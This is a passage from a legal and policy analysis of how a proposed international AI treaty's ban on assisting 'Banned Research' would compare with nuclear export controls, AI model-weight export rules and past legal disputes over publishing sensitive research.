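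The ICRC holds that a state can assist by omission, and several governments in the TPNW talks thought that letting nuclear weapons pass through one's territory would count as assistance. But a party does not have to stop other states from committing prohibited acts elsewhere. The United States suggested in 2016 that a party to the future treaty might feel obliged to block all nuclear cooperation within NATO. Casey-Maslen called this clearly wrong, because assisting does not mean permitting. Likewise, a party to an AI treaty would not be assisting a foreign project by failing to sabotage it, though it might be if it knowingly let the project use a government data centre.

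### Deciding whether an act breaks the duty

To judge whether a particular act breaches the duty, one can ask the following questions in order. If the answer to any of the first four is no, nobody has breached it.

1. Does the treaty bind the state concerned, and does its assistance clause cover this recipient? "Anyone" includes companies and non-parties, while the NPT wording covers only non-nuclear-weapon states.
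2. Is the recipient carrying out an activity that the treaty forbids, or close to doing so? The activity must be identifiable, though it need not succeed.
3. Did the act contribute significantly to that activity, or would it normally do so? If it was encouragement or inducement, did it make the activity significantly more attractive?
4. Did whoever acted intend this result, or know with reasonable certainty that it would follow? A suspicion is not enough unless the treaty adds "should have known".
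5. Whose act was it? If a state body acted, or a private person on the state's instructions or under its control, the state has breached its duty not to assist.
6. If the act was purely private, did the treaty oblige the state to prevent it, and did the state fail to make reasonable efforts? The state is in breach only if both are true.

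## Which knowledge export controls cover, and which they exempt

Governments agree on a list of machines, materials and programs, and control the information that people need to make or run them. Most other information can leave the country freely, unless it seems to be going to a weapons programme. Tying the controls to a list makes licensing decisions manageable, because a licensing officer has to decide in advance, with little to go on except the applicant's account of who wants the information and why. A tribunal that applies a non-assistance duty instead judges an act afterwards, by how much it contributed to something forbidden.

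Checking technology against a control list works better for centrifuges than for AI models. Few lists have an entry for a general-purpose model, and an officer who finds no listed item usually has no decision to make.

### What counts as technology

*Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency, contains the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines for dual-use exports. They define technology as "specific information required" for the development, production or use of an item on the group's list. The Wassenaar Arrangement's definition uses "necessary" instead of "required" and refers to "a product" instead of a listed item, according to Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

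Both groups divide technology into technical data and technical assistance. Technical data is recorded knowledge. The NSG's examples are "blueprints, plans, diagrams, models, formulae, engineering designs and specifications, manuals and instructions", on paper or on media such as disks. Technical assistance is knowledge that people pass on themselves, and the NSG's examples are "instruction, skills, training, working knowledge, consulting services". The same person can provide both, as when an adviser brings a manual.

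A file of settings for a training run would be technical data under these definitions, and a conversation about those settings would be technical assistance. The definitions explicitly include consulting, which is missing from the MIRI draft's eight examples of help. Renting out chips is different, because the customer can use a machine without learning how to build one or train a model on it.

The definition also covers early work, because "development" means every phase before production. The NSG's examples include design research, design concepts and prototype testing. The supplier rules therefore start earlier in the making of a bomb than the midpoint, where Alva Myrdal wanted the NPT's ban to start, although they require only a licence.

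### Wassenaar's General Technology Note

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) opens with a short General Technology Note, which explains when information about a listed item needs a licence. Member states repeat the note in their own rules, and Global Affairs Canada's export guide, for instance, uses the same wording.

An officer applying the note first looks for a listed item. One entry covers machines that wind fibre into composite parts and can coordinate their movements along three or more programmed axes. The entry does not cover a winding machine with only two such axes, or the information needed to build one.

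Information about a machine on the control list is covered only if it serves the machine's development, production or use. Design drawings and operating manuals meet this condition, but price lists don't.

The information must also be "required", a term Wassenaar limits to the portion of technology that is "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". A method for coordinating the third axis qualifies, because the third axis puts the machine on the list. Instructions for wiring the motors probably don't qualify, even though the machine can't be built without them, because a two-axis machine needs them too.

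Information that passes these tests "remains under control even when applicable to any uncontrolled item". The exporter would still need a licence to supply the coordination method to a maker of fishing rods who wanted it for an unlisted machine.

The note exempts some information from control. A company licensed to export the winding machine may also send the minimum information the buyer needs to install, operate, check and repair it, except under a few sensitive entries. The same applies to machines that need no licence. There are also three general exemptions, which matter most for researchers.

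Controls do not apply to technology already in the public domain. The NSG defines this as technology or software made available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyright doesn't count as a restriction, so a journal article remains in the public domain even if the publisher owns the rights. A draft circulated among fifty colleagues under a promise of confidentiality does not qualify. On a strict reading, model weights do not qualify either if anyone can download them but the terms forbid passing them on.

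Because the definition is in the past tense, it plainly covers a paper that is already online, but it is less clear whether it covers putting a controlled result online for the first time. Governments and researchers have disputed that point for decades.

The NSG defines basic scientific research as experimental or theoretical work undertaken "principally to acquire new knowledge" of fundamental principles and observable facts, and "not primarily directed toward a specific practical aim or objective". The test is therefore the purpose of the work. A study of why neural networks can handle examples they have never seen might qualify, but a study of how to train them for half the money would probably fail, however mathematical it was. Much machine-learning research seeks both new knowledge and a practical result, so someone has to decide which is the main aim.

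An inventor who wants a patent has to describe the invention to a patent office. The Wassenaar Arrangement exempts the minimum information necessary for the application, but not the further details a customer would need to make the invention work well.

Export control and the MIRI draft differ most sharply in these exemptions. Export control exempts published work because it is public. The MIRI draft expressly names publishing as a forbidden form of assistance, and it does not exempt basic research. A government that implemented the draft through its ordinary export law would therefore fail to ban publishing.

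### How the nuclear rules differ

The NSG's dual-use guidelines exempt technology in the public domain and basic scientific research, but not patent applications. They also lack a special definition of "required". They subject technology "directly associated" with a listed item to as much scrutiny as the item itself, as far as national law allows. This test is broader than Wassenaar's "peculiarly responsible", so a nuclear licensing officer could plausibly hold back wiring instructions that Wassenaar's note would allow.

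In a letter from a British Foreign Office file, which an online archive posted as *Pages 80-81 from FCO 177-1350* (2023), an official argued that specific information about nuclear equipment could matter more to a proliferator than the equipment itself. The official therefore wanted the guidelines for purely nuclear exports to adopt, without exception, the stricter definition of technology from the dual-use guidelines.

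Even when the guidelines cover some information, officers must still decide whether to release it. The NSG asks them to consider whether the stated use makes sense for the user, whether the recipient has bought things secretly or illegally before, and whether it has diverted earlier exports. They should also obtain a statement of the intended use and an assurance that neither the transfer nor "any replica thereof" will serve a nuclear explosive. For countries that do not follow the guidelines, they should make sure that the recipient will ask for consent before passing anything on. The assurance about replicas is worth much less for a file than for a machine tool, which is hard to copy. Anyone who has the file can copy it in seconds, and the supplier may never find out.

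Each government in the NSG decides on licence applications itself, not as part of the group, according to the NSG's account in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). According to the same account, almost all refusals have concerned states with nuclear programmes outside international inspection. Nuclear export officers can therefore start by checking whether the recipient's country has such a programme. AI has no comparable inspection system, so an officer would have to judge each laboratory separately.

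### Catch-all controls

Buyers exploit gaps in control lists. By the early 1990s, one party to the NPT had acquired dual-use goods that the NSG did not cover and used them to build equipment that the group did cover. The NSG responded by adopting its dual-use list in 1992. In 2004 it added a catch-all control, which requires a licence for unlisted items depending on their intended use.

Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines, governments should require a licence to transfer unlisted items that "are or may be intended" for a nuclear explosive activity, which includes research on a nuclear explosive device as well as building one. "May be intended" is easier to meet than the International Committee of the Red Cross's knowledge test for the nuclear ban treaty, so an exporter might need a licence for a transfer that would not breach the treaty.

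As Brockmann describes them, catch-all controls apply to unlisted software and technology bound for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, the missiles that carry them, or military uses in a country under a UN arms embargo. In a 2005 paper, the Council of the European Union took the view that the catch-all article of the EU's export regulation covered intangible transfers.

Catch-all controls resemble a non-assistance duty more than any other part of export law does, because they depend mostly on what the recipient is doing and very little on what the exporter sends. But they are triggered only by links to weapons or armed forces, so they don't cover a civilian company that trains a model above an agreed limit. A state that joined an AI treaty would have to add a new trigger to its law, such as knowledge that the recipient is doing Banned Research.

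Adding a new trigger would also require deciding whether the exemptions apply to it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) exempts public-domain information in the notes to its control list, but its catch-all is in the main guidelines and covers items that are not on the list. The wording alone allows either answer. Requiring a licence to send a published paper to a weapons laboratory would achieve little, since the laboratory's staff can download it, but requiring one for a visit to explain the paper might serve a purpose.

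### Applying the tests to algorithms, data and models

The word "models" in the definition of technical data presumably meant engineering models, but Brockmann thinks that technical data could conceivably include AI algorithms, training data and fully trained models. These might also count as software, which matters because software needs a licence if a list describes it or if it is "specially designed or modified" for a listed item. Some states apply that phrase more strictly than others.

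Software and technology have different exemptions. Wassenaar's General Software Note exempts programs in the public domain and most programs that anyone can buy without restriction and install without much help, but it has no exemption for basic research. Unpublished code from a basic research project might therefore need a licence as software even though the ideas in it are exempt as technology. Model weights are harder to classify. The NSG defines software as a collection of programs, or sequences of instructions for a computer. Weights are numbers that a program reads, which suggests they are technology.

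Brockmann expects most basic machine-learning algorithms to fail the "required" test even when the finished model is controlled, because they have so many other uses. Training data varies more in whether it passes. Raw data has no particular use, but people select and label it for a purpose that shows in the result. Thousands of labelled pictures of tanks reveal more about their owner's plans than a copy of the public web does. Many arms manufacturers prepare or commission their own data, which makes it easier to show that a data set or model belongs to a particular weapon. An off-the-shelf general-purpose model might end up in the same weapon, but Brockmann thinks governments cannot control every such model without seriously disrupting AI development and trade.

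Controlling only knowledge "required" for a listed item is a sensible way to identify AI specific to a missile. It is nearly useless for restricting research on general AI, because the more widely useful a method is, the less likely it is to be "required" for any one listed item. The MIRI draft, by contrast, mainly targets general methods.

The US control list includes advanced AI chips and technology for them, so a confidential chip design needs a licence for many destinations. A training method runs on the same chips but doesn't help them reach the processing speed that put them on the list. It is therefore not "required" for them under Wassenaar's definition, and the chip controls don't cover it.

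Governments could add more AI technology to their export control lists. Brockmann suggests entries for sensitive applications such as facial recognition, with technical parameters that would make the related data and models easier to classify. He also wants governments to publish how they interpret "required" and "specially designed", and to extend military end-use controls to more high-risk destinations and users.

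New Wassenaar entries need consensus, and SIPRI reports that a Russian veto has blocked several. The group still updated its lists at its December 2025 meeting, according to its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). But a growing number of governments have added the blocked items to their own control lists. The EU's dual-use list of November 2025 was the first to include emerging technologies that the supplier groups had not agreed on, according to *EU updates dual-use control list* by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Single governments have also made the main attempts to list advanced AI models.

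### The American entry for model weights

In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US dual-use export controls, issued the *AI Diffusion Rule*. Much of it concerned chips, but it also created an entry for model weights, the numerical values that training produces. The entry's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) was 4E091, in which 4 stands for computers and E for technology.

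The entry had a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute, a hundred times the cap in the MIRI draft. It exempted weights that a developer had published. The entry listed weights themselves, so an officer would not have had to decide whether they were required for something else.

The control also applied outside the United States. Weights from a foreign laboratory fell under American rules if the laboratory had trained the model on advanced chips that were themselves subject to those rules. They remained covered after someone fine-tuned them (trained them further on a narrower task) or compressed them. A French company that trained a large enough model in France on such chips might have needed an American licence to send the weights to Brazil.

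BIS's warning to cloud companies was the closest the rule came to a non-assistance duty. If a customer from outside a short list of favoured countries rented computing power to train a model covered by 4E091, BIS saw a "substantial risk" that the customer would then take the weights abroad without a licence. If the customer did so, the provider would have "aided and abetted" the violation. BIS told providers to ask whether the customer meant to export the model, and if so to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. As with Article 16 of the rules on state responsibility, the helper's guilt depended on a later wrong by someone else.

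BIS never enforced any of this. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would replace the rule. The entry stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS removed it in a rule mainly about chips and remote access to them, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

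The episode is poor evidence about whether a control on weights would work, because nobody tried it. It does suggest that such a control is politically fragile when packaged with worldwide limits on chip sales. Entry 4E091 also covered only a model's weights, not the methods used to train it, so a laboratory could have explained to a foreign rival how to train the same model without exporting anything the entry listed.

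### China's draft list

China has a catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, a company needs a licence to export a restricted technology but only has to file the contract with the commerce ministry to export an unlisted one. AI has been in the catalogue since August 2020. Clifford Chance, another law firm, lists two of the 2020 entries, which cover interactive AI interfaces and personalised recommendations based on data analysis.

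On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to its export controls. The draft would place 14 in the prohibited class and 26 in the restricted class, as the state newspaper Global Times reports in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The prohibited class would include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve national defence, critical information systems or core government work. Whether a technology is listed depends on whose data and systems are involved, and there is no single compute threshold like the one in 4E091.

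China's commerce ministry gave misuse as one reason for the controls, citing AI that can write and modify malicious software without human help. It also promised that most AI technology would stay freely exportable, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country. That description is hard to reconcile with the timing, since AsiaOne also reports that in July officials had discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models.

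China's draft controls would exempt technology that is already public through academic papers or open-source releases. This resembles the public-domain exemption in Wassenaar, to which China does not belong, and has the same gap, because it covers only what is already public. New open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) quotes an account linked to state television as saying that by 22 October the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them for use abroad. So the government has a say before a model is released, even though it may not control the model once it is public.

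The draft also does not cover access through websites, apps, online software services or application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another. So a foreign customer may query a restricted model that runs on its developer's own servers, although installing it on a server abroad would be an export.

This line is reasonable for ordinary trade, because the developer keeps the weights and can cut a customer off. It would not suit a non-assistance duty, because a few months of access to a strong research model might help a foreign laboratory more than a set of older weights would. A treaty that copied the Chinese exclusion would permit that help.

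The comment period on the draft closed on 15 November, and no final list had appeared by early December. Exporters have had to register certain technology transfers since 16 October.

### Three transfers put through the tests

Suppose that an engineer at a leading laboratory has three things to offer a civilian developer abroad:

- a conference paper on a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's settings during training, which cuts the compute needed for a given result by a fifth;
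- an unpublished training recipe, with the data mixture, settings and workarounds that the laboratory used for a run of 10^25 FLOP;
- a phone call, in which the engineer helps the developer's staff to fix a large training run that keeps failing.

Under Wassenaar's current list, all three can be exported without a licence. A general-purpose model is not a listed item, so the officer does not need to ask what is required for it. A licence would be needed only if the developer worked for a weapons programme and triggered a catch-all control.

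If Wassenaar's members added an entry for any model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, the cap in the MIRI draft, the recipe would need a licence because it is non-public technical data for developing a listed item and its aim is practical. The instructions for keeping a very large run stable would also count as "required", since a run that collapses halfway may never reach the threshold. The laboratory could freely send a page on installing common software, because that information is not "required".

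The phone call is technical assistance, even though the information is spoken rather than written. Whether the advice needs a licence depends on the fault. If training becomes unstable only at very large scale, the advice needs a licence for the same reason the recipe does. If the cause is a loose network cable in a cluster that the developer bought legally, the advice may be exempt as the minimum necessary for repair. The engineer might not know which fault it is until partway through the call, so a careful employer would apply for a licence beforehand.

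Export controls do not cover the paper once it is public, whatever its content. Before then, the exemption for basic research would probably not apply, because the optimizer has a practical aim. But even an unpublished draft might not be controlled. The entry defines a controlled model by the compute used to train it, with a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, and the optimizer is not "required" to reach that threshold because it reduces the compute a developer needs. A list based on a compute threshold would therefore tend to miss research that weakens the threshold. Drafters could avoid this by defining controlled models by their capabilities, which are hard to measure, or by listing efficiency methods directly, as Article VIII of the MIRI draft does.

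| Transfer to a civilian developer | Wassenaar list today | With an entry for models above 10^24 FLOP | MIRI draft, if the subject is Banned Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published paper on an optimizer | Free | Free | Forbidden |
| Unpublished training recipe | Free | Needs a licence | Forbidden |
| Phone call about a failed run | Free | Depends on the fault | Forbidden |

A licence requirement is also milder than a ban. A licensing officer could approve the recipe for a trusted laboratory in an allied country and refuse it elsewhere. Paragraph 4 of Article VIII allows no such discretion and applies to allies and rivals alike.

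## Publishing algorithmic advances

Export controls do not apply to the optimizer paper once it is public, but the MIRI draft forbids publishing it if its subject is Banned. A less explicit treaty might copy only verbs such as "assist" from the nuclear or chemical treaties. Lawyers would then have to decide whether publishing a paper for everyone counts as assisting anyone.

The argument that it does has three premises:

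1. The duty covers help given "in any way", so it doesn't matter that the help takes the form of a paper.
2. A paper on the internet reaches every developer, including those doing forbidden work.
3. The method in the paper materially advances that work.

If all three are true, a state laboratory that posts the paper puts its government in breach. A government that lets a private researcher post it is also in breach if the treaty obliges it to prevent private assistance.

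### Whether a paper assists anyone

The phrase "in any way" makes clear that a document can be assistance, but someone must still receive help with something forbidden. Defenders of publication would argue that a paper is not addressed to anyone in particular. Teachers and consultants know whom they are helping, whereas an author who posts a paper may never learn who read it. The standard examples of assistance under the weapons treaties, such as lending engineers or money, all involve a known recipient.

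The chemical and nuclear ban treaties forbid assisting "anyone", and neither requires the helper to choose the recipient. A government that left crates of rifles along a border for whoever came by would have helped the rebels who collected them. How closely publishing a paper resembles this depends on the paper. Only a handful of organisations can use a technique for keeping a 10^25 FLOP training run stable, and its author could probably name most of them. A faster optimizer for all neural networks is also useful to hospitals and weather services, so publishing it is much harder to describe as helping a forbidden project.

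A second objection is that the causal link between publishing a method and a forbidden project's success is weak. The project's researchers read hundreds of papers, might have found the method themselves, and must still make it work. Nuclear history gives this objection some support. *The Challenge of Software and Technology Transfers to Non-Proliferation Efforts* (Bromley and Maletta, 2018) recounts that the spy Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet scientists a detailed description of the first American bomb, but they still needed four years to explode their own because they lacked tacit knowledge, the judgement people gain only by doing the work. Bromley and Maletta conclude that a shortage of tacit knowledge slows a determined programme but does not stop it.

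This objection is weaker for AI. Soviet engineers had to rebuild industrial processes, while an AI developer can download a method with working code and try it the same day. Papers also convey the results of expensive experiments. A University of Chicago group found in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest past advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate. A laboratory with few chips may therefore benefit most from a paper's report that the method still worked at large scale.

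Authors also rarely know of a forbidden project that will use their work, and the ICRC reads the nuclear ban treaty as requiring reasonable certainty. Someone arguing for a breach could reply that it is enough to be certain that some member of a group will use the work. If three laboratories outside the treaty have announced runs above the cap, a government that releases a method for such runs can be nearly certain that at least one will try it. That argument seems right, but it applies to few papers.

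Under a treaty that uses only general verbs such as "assist", publishing would seldom be a breach. The clearest exception would be a state laboratory that released a method for very large training runs while its government knew of a forbidden project that needed it. Practice under the NPT supports this reading. Its parties have published nuclear physics openly since 1970, and there is no well-known case of one party accusing another of assisting a bomb programme through a journal article. The question does not arise under the MIRI draft, which names publishing explicitly and sets no condition about knowledge or effect.

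### Publishing and the public-domain exemption

Defenders of publication also point out that export controls exempt knowledge in the public domain. But knowledge enters the public domain by being published, so an author who relies on the exemption to justify publishing is assuming that the knowledge is already exempt.

If Wassenaar's members had listed models above 10^24 FLOP, a laboratory would need a licence to email the unpublished training recipe abroad. Once the laboratory had posted the recipe on its website, anyone could send it anywhere. If posting needed no licence, the control would be close to voluntary, because a laboratory that was refused a licence could publish instead. If posting did need a licence, the government would be licensing publication, and the exemption for published information would protect only people who passed the recipe on afterwards.

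American dual-use rules mostly take the permissive view. They exempt published information and the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. This loophole is tolerable in ordinary trade because few companies would publish a valuable method just to avoid applying for a licence. It is more worrying under a non-assistance duty, because a government could help an ally's forbidden project by publishing what it was not allowed to send.

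The exemption is also no defence under a treaty that expressly covers publishing unless the drafters include it, because it is part of export law. They would need to decide how to treat methods that were public before they were banned. Under the wording of the MIRI clause, a textbook that explains a ten-year-old method could breach the treaty if the technical body later bans research on that method. Limiting the ban to first publication would prevent this absurd result and would barely weaken it, because the old paper would still be online.

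### What a method is worth under a compute limit

Suppose a treaty caps training at 10^24 FLOP and someone publishes a method that makes training three times as efficient. A run of 10^24 FLOP can now produce a model that would have needed 3 × 10^24 FLOP before, about as much as DeepSeek-V3 took to train. Developers can therefore train more capable models without exceeding the cap. The method also helps developers who train in secret. A model that would have taken two years to train on 16 undeclared H100s now takes eight months.

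The treaty body could respond by lowering the cap to a third of its old level. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that training thresholds will have to fall as efficiency improves. Publication helps with this, because inspectors can't adjust a cap for a method that a laboratory keeps secret. Under the MIRI draft, according to Scher and colleagues, inspectors would also check that monitored runs use only approved methods, for instance those on a whitelist. A law-abiding laboratory then couldn't use a newly published method in runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP until the technical body approved it. Laboratories could still use the method in smaller runs, in hidden ones and in countries outside the treaty.

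Gains from separate papers don't multiply neatly, so two more such papers might not bring the total gain to the theoretical 27-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested a set of well-known improvements separately and then together. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold saving, but the combined improvements gave a 7.9-fold saving.

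### How fast methods improve

The threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues use is at the low end of recent estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two to six times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates four to eight times a year from Meta's Llama models, with wide margins of error. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter from February 2026, gives a best guess of ten times a year, with an 80 percent interval from two to fifty. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly compute requirements fall, based on the least compute any model has needed to reach a given score.

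The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, which is a hundred times the MIRI cap. The table shows how long it would take to close that gap at each rate if research continued at a steady pace.

| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 10^24 FLOP does the work of 10^26 today |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 3 times | 4.2 years |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | 6.6 to 2.6 years |
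| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4 to 8 times | 3.3 to 2.2 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 2 years |
| MIRI, catch-up rate | 60 times | 1.1 years |

None of these figures deserves much confidence. Developers seldom disclose training compute, and benchmarks become outdated too quickly to measure long trends. MIRI's figure also depends on subjective weights for different levels of capability. Epoch AI warns that such estimates often fit a line to only a few models, and concedes that one of its author's earlier estimates might be up to nine times too fast.

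The estimates also include gains from better training data, which may account for most of the total, according to Epoch AI. Distillation, for example, trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early distilled model kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with about 3 percent of its training compute. Releasing a good dataset, or a strong model that anyone can download and distill, may therefore pass on more progress than publishing a paper about training methods.

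It is also unclear how much of the gain small developers can get. Gundlach and colleagues started from an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed innovations from a small model one at a time and measured how much extra compute it then needed. Together, these innovations explained less than a tenfold gain at small scale. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older network design, grew from about 8 times to 29 times as they required better performance from the models. When they extrapolated to 2023 compute levels, the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for 88 percent, on a logarithmic scale, of the gains they could reconstruct.

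Publishing a new method may still be dangerous under a cap, even if this result suggests that someone with little compute would gain little from it. The experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, and 16 H100s can do ten thousand times as much in a week, so even a hidden cluster is large by comparison. The result also depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

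Researchers might also change what they look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress has favoured large runs, but suggests that a long-term limit on compute could lead developers to find methods that make better use of small runs. A treaty that capped compute would create that incentive, so past data may understate how much papers would help small developers under it.

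### What developers publish and withhold

Companies already keep much of this knowledge secret for commercial reasons. Google published the transformer in 2017, and its rivals built their language models on it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced tougher internal review and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI (Nolan 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). A DeepMind researcher told the newspaper they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper now, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.

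John Ioannidis of Stanford and his team examined all 317 AI companies that had reached a private valuation of more than a billion dollars. More than half had never led a scientific paper or preprint, according to 许 (2026) in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*. Of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees, eight had written five or more papers that met the study's criteria. The study left out blog posts and technical reports, where companies now announce much of their work, so it understates how much they disclose. But an index from Stanford University (2025) found that the whole industry is opaque about training data and training compute, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that frontier laboratories are disclosing less. Anthropic and OpenAI have also sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish because they worry about trade secrets, according to Stan (2026) in *AI labs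 sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*.

Chinese companies are more open than American ones. The Ioannidis study found that they consistently published more papers, according to a *Science* article quoted on the blog Roughly Daily. DeepSeek releases model weights for anyone to download, mostly under a permissive licence. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company restated its commitment to open weights on 3 December 2026, arguing that they speed up academic research and let outsiders inspect how models behave.

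The same DeepSeek policy has three tiers for releasing model weights, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). DeepSeek can release a model that is weaker than the strongest open model, but one that matches or exceeds it first needs further analysis, mitigation and approval. At the highest tier, DeepSeek must document a sufficient safety margin before it publishes the weights. It applies the tiers separately to cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, manipulation and loss of control. These conditions concern weights, so they would not stop DeepSeek from explaining how it trained a model it had decided not to release.

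A treaty ban on publishing would therefore affect the leading American companies relatively little. It would mainly restrict universities and developers that still publish, many of them Chinese. China might see that as a bad deal, particularly since American companies could keep secretly using their unpublished methods unless inspectors caught them. The DeepMind embargo suggests that researchers will tolerate some delay, though former staff told Nolan that the company's shift from open-ended research to products had made it less attractive. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a six-month delay is equivalent to a factor of about 1.7 in compute.

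### The hydrogen bomb article

The American law on nuclear weapons data is the closest precedent for a treaty that bans research results as such. Under the Atomic Energy Act, all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" unless the government declassifies it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted no matter who produced it or whether an official ever saw it.

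In 1979 The Progressive, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified documents and drew on public sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants. The government argued that the article was Restricted Data even if much of the information in it was public, and asked a federal court to block publication.

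In United States v. The Progressive, Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March 1979 that barred the magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. Eight years earlier, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought this case was different because the danger was far graver and a statute specifically allowed an injunction. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster, though he accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide.

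The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeal court had ruled, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer interested in nuclear weapons. The letter contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, and The Progressive published the article in its November issue.

Warren's reasoning supports the argument that publication can be assistance, because he found that an article addressed to no one in particular could speed up a weapons programme. His ruling is weak legal authority because no higher court reviewed it. The injunction also delayed the information by only about six months, and a second amateur had worked much of it out.

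Scher and colleagues cite American limits on publishing nuclear research as a precedent for their restrictions. An AI version would need a law that made Banned Research secret from the moment it was created, including work a student did alone on a laptop. Nuclear weapons data came largely from government laboratories whose staff had security clearances, and the subject is fairly well defined. Methods for cheaper training come from companies and universities worldwide and are hard to separate from the rest of computer science. Several groups may also find the same method around the same time, so an order against one author could fail as quickly as the order against the magazine did.

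### Encryption code

The United States once controlled the export of encryption software as a munition. Bromley and Maletta call the resulting disputes the "crypto-wars", in which programmers objected that the controls weakened computer security, hurt American companies and violated free speech. The rules could depend on the medium alone. In 1994 the State Department let people export a book of encryption code without a licence but required one for a disk containing the same code.

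Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption algorithm he had written and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. In 1996 a federal district court held that source code is speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled by two votes to one that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a ban imposed before publication. Officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline for answering applicants, and courts could not review a refusal.

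That victory did not set a lasting precedent, because the full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. In January 2000 the government changed the rules so that people could post publicly available encryption code online after notifying officials, and a court dismissed Bernstein's remaining case in 2003. The Sixth Circuit also held in Junger v. Daley (2000) that source code is protected speech. That ruling still stands, though it did not strike down the export rules.

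The panel's objections would apply to the MIRI draft almost unchanged. Article VIII leaves open what is Banned, sets no deadline, and provides no appeal for an author who wants to publish. A workable publishing clause would need precise categories and a quick decision that a court could review. The encryption cases are less helpful on model weights, because the judges reasoned that programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas, and hardly anyone reads billions of numerical weights that way. But a publishing clause would mostly cover methods papers in plain English, which have the strongest protection.

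### Limits on what the United States could promise

A treaty cannot override the First Amendment. In Reid v. Covert (1957), four Supreme Court justices wrote that no agreement with a foreign country can free the government from the Constitution's limits, and American lawyers generally accept this. If the United States joined a treaty that banned publishing, its courts would still apply the ordinary rules on prior restraint, which heavily favour the publisher unless the harm is grave and direct. One judge found that a bomb design came close enough to that standard to block publication. The government would have a much harder case against a paper showing how to cut training costs by a fifth, because any harm would depend on many later decisions by other people.

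The United States could protect itself with a reservation, a formal statement that it does not accept part of a treaty. It made one when it joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, because the covenant requires states to prohibit war propaganda and some kinds of hate speech. But a reservation on publishing would leave American researchers free to post what researchers in China could not, and China would have little reason to accept that.

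Secrecy agreements are a more promising route. In Snepp v. United States (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review before publication. The government could put similar terms in employment contracts and some research grants, and AI companies already bind their staff to secrecy. Such agreements would probably cover most people who work on very large training runs. They would not cover independent researchers or most academics, who can still find useful methods on modest hardware.

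### A licence for the flu papers

Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets. In 2011 he submitted a paper on the work to *Science*. An American biosecurity board asked for some details to be left out of the paper, then changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing a revised version.

The Dutch government instead said that publishing the paper abroad was an export of controlled technology under the EU's dual-use regulation and required a licence. Fouchier's institution applied under protest, arguing that the work was basic scientific research. The government granted the licence in April, and Science published the paper in June.

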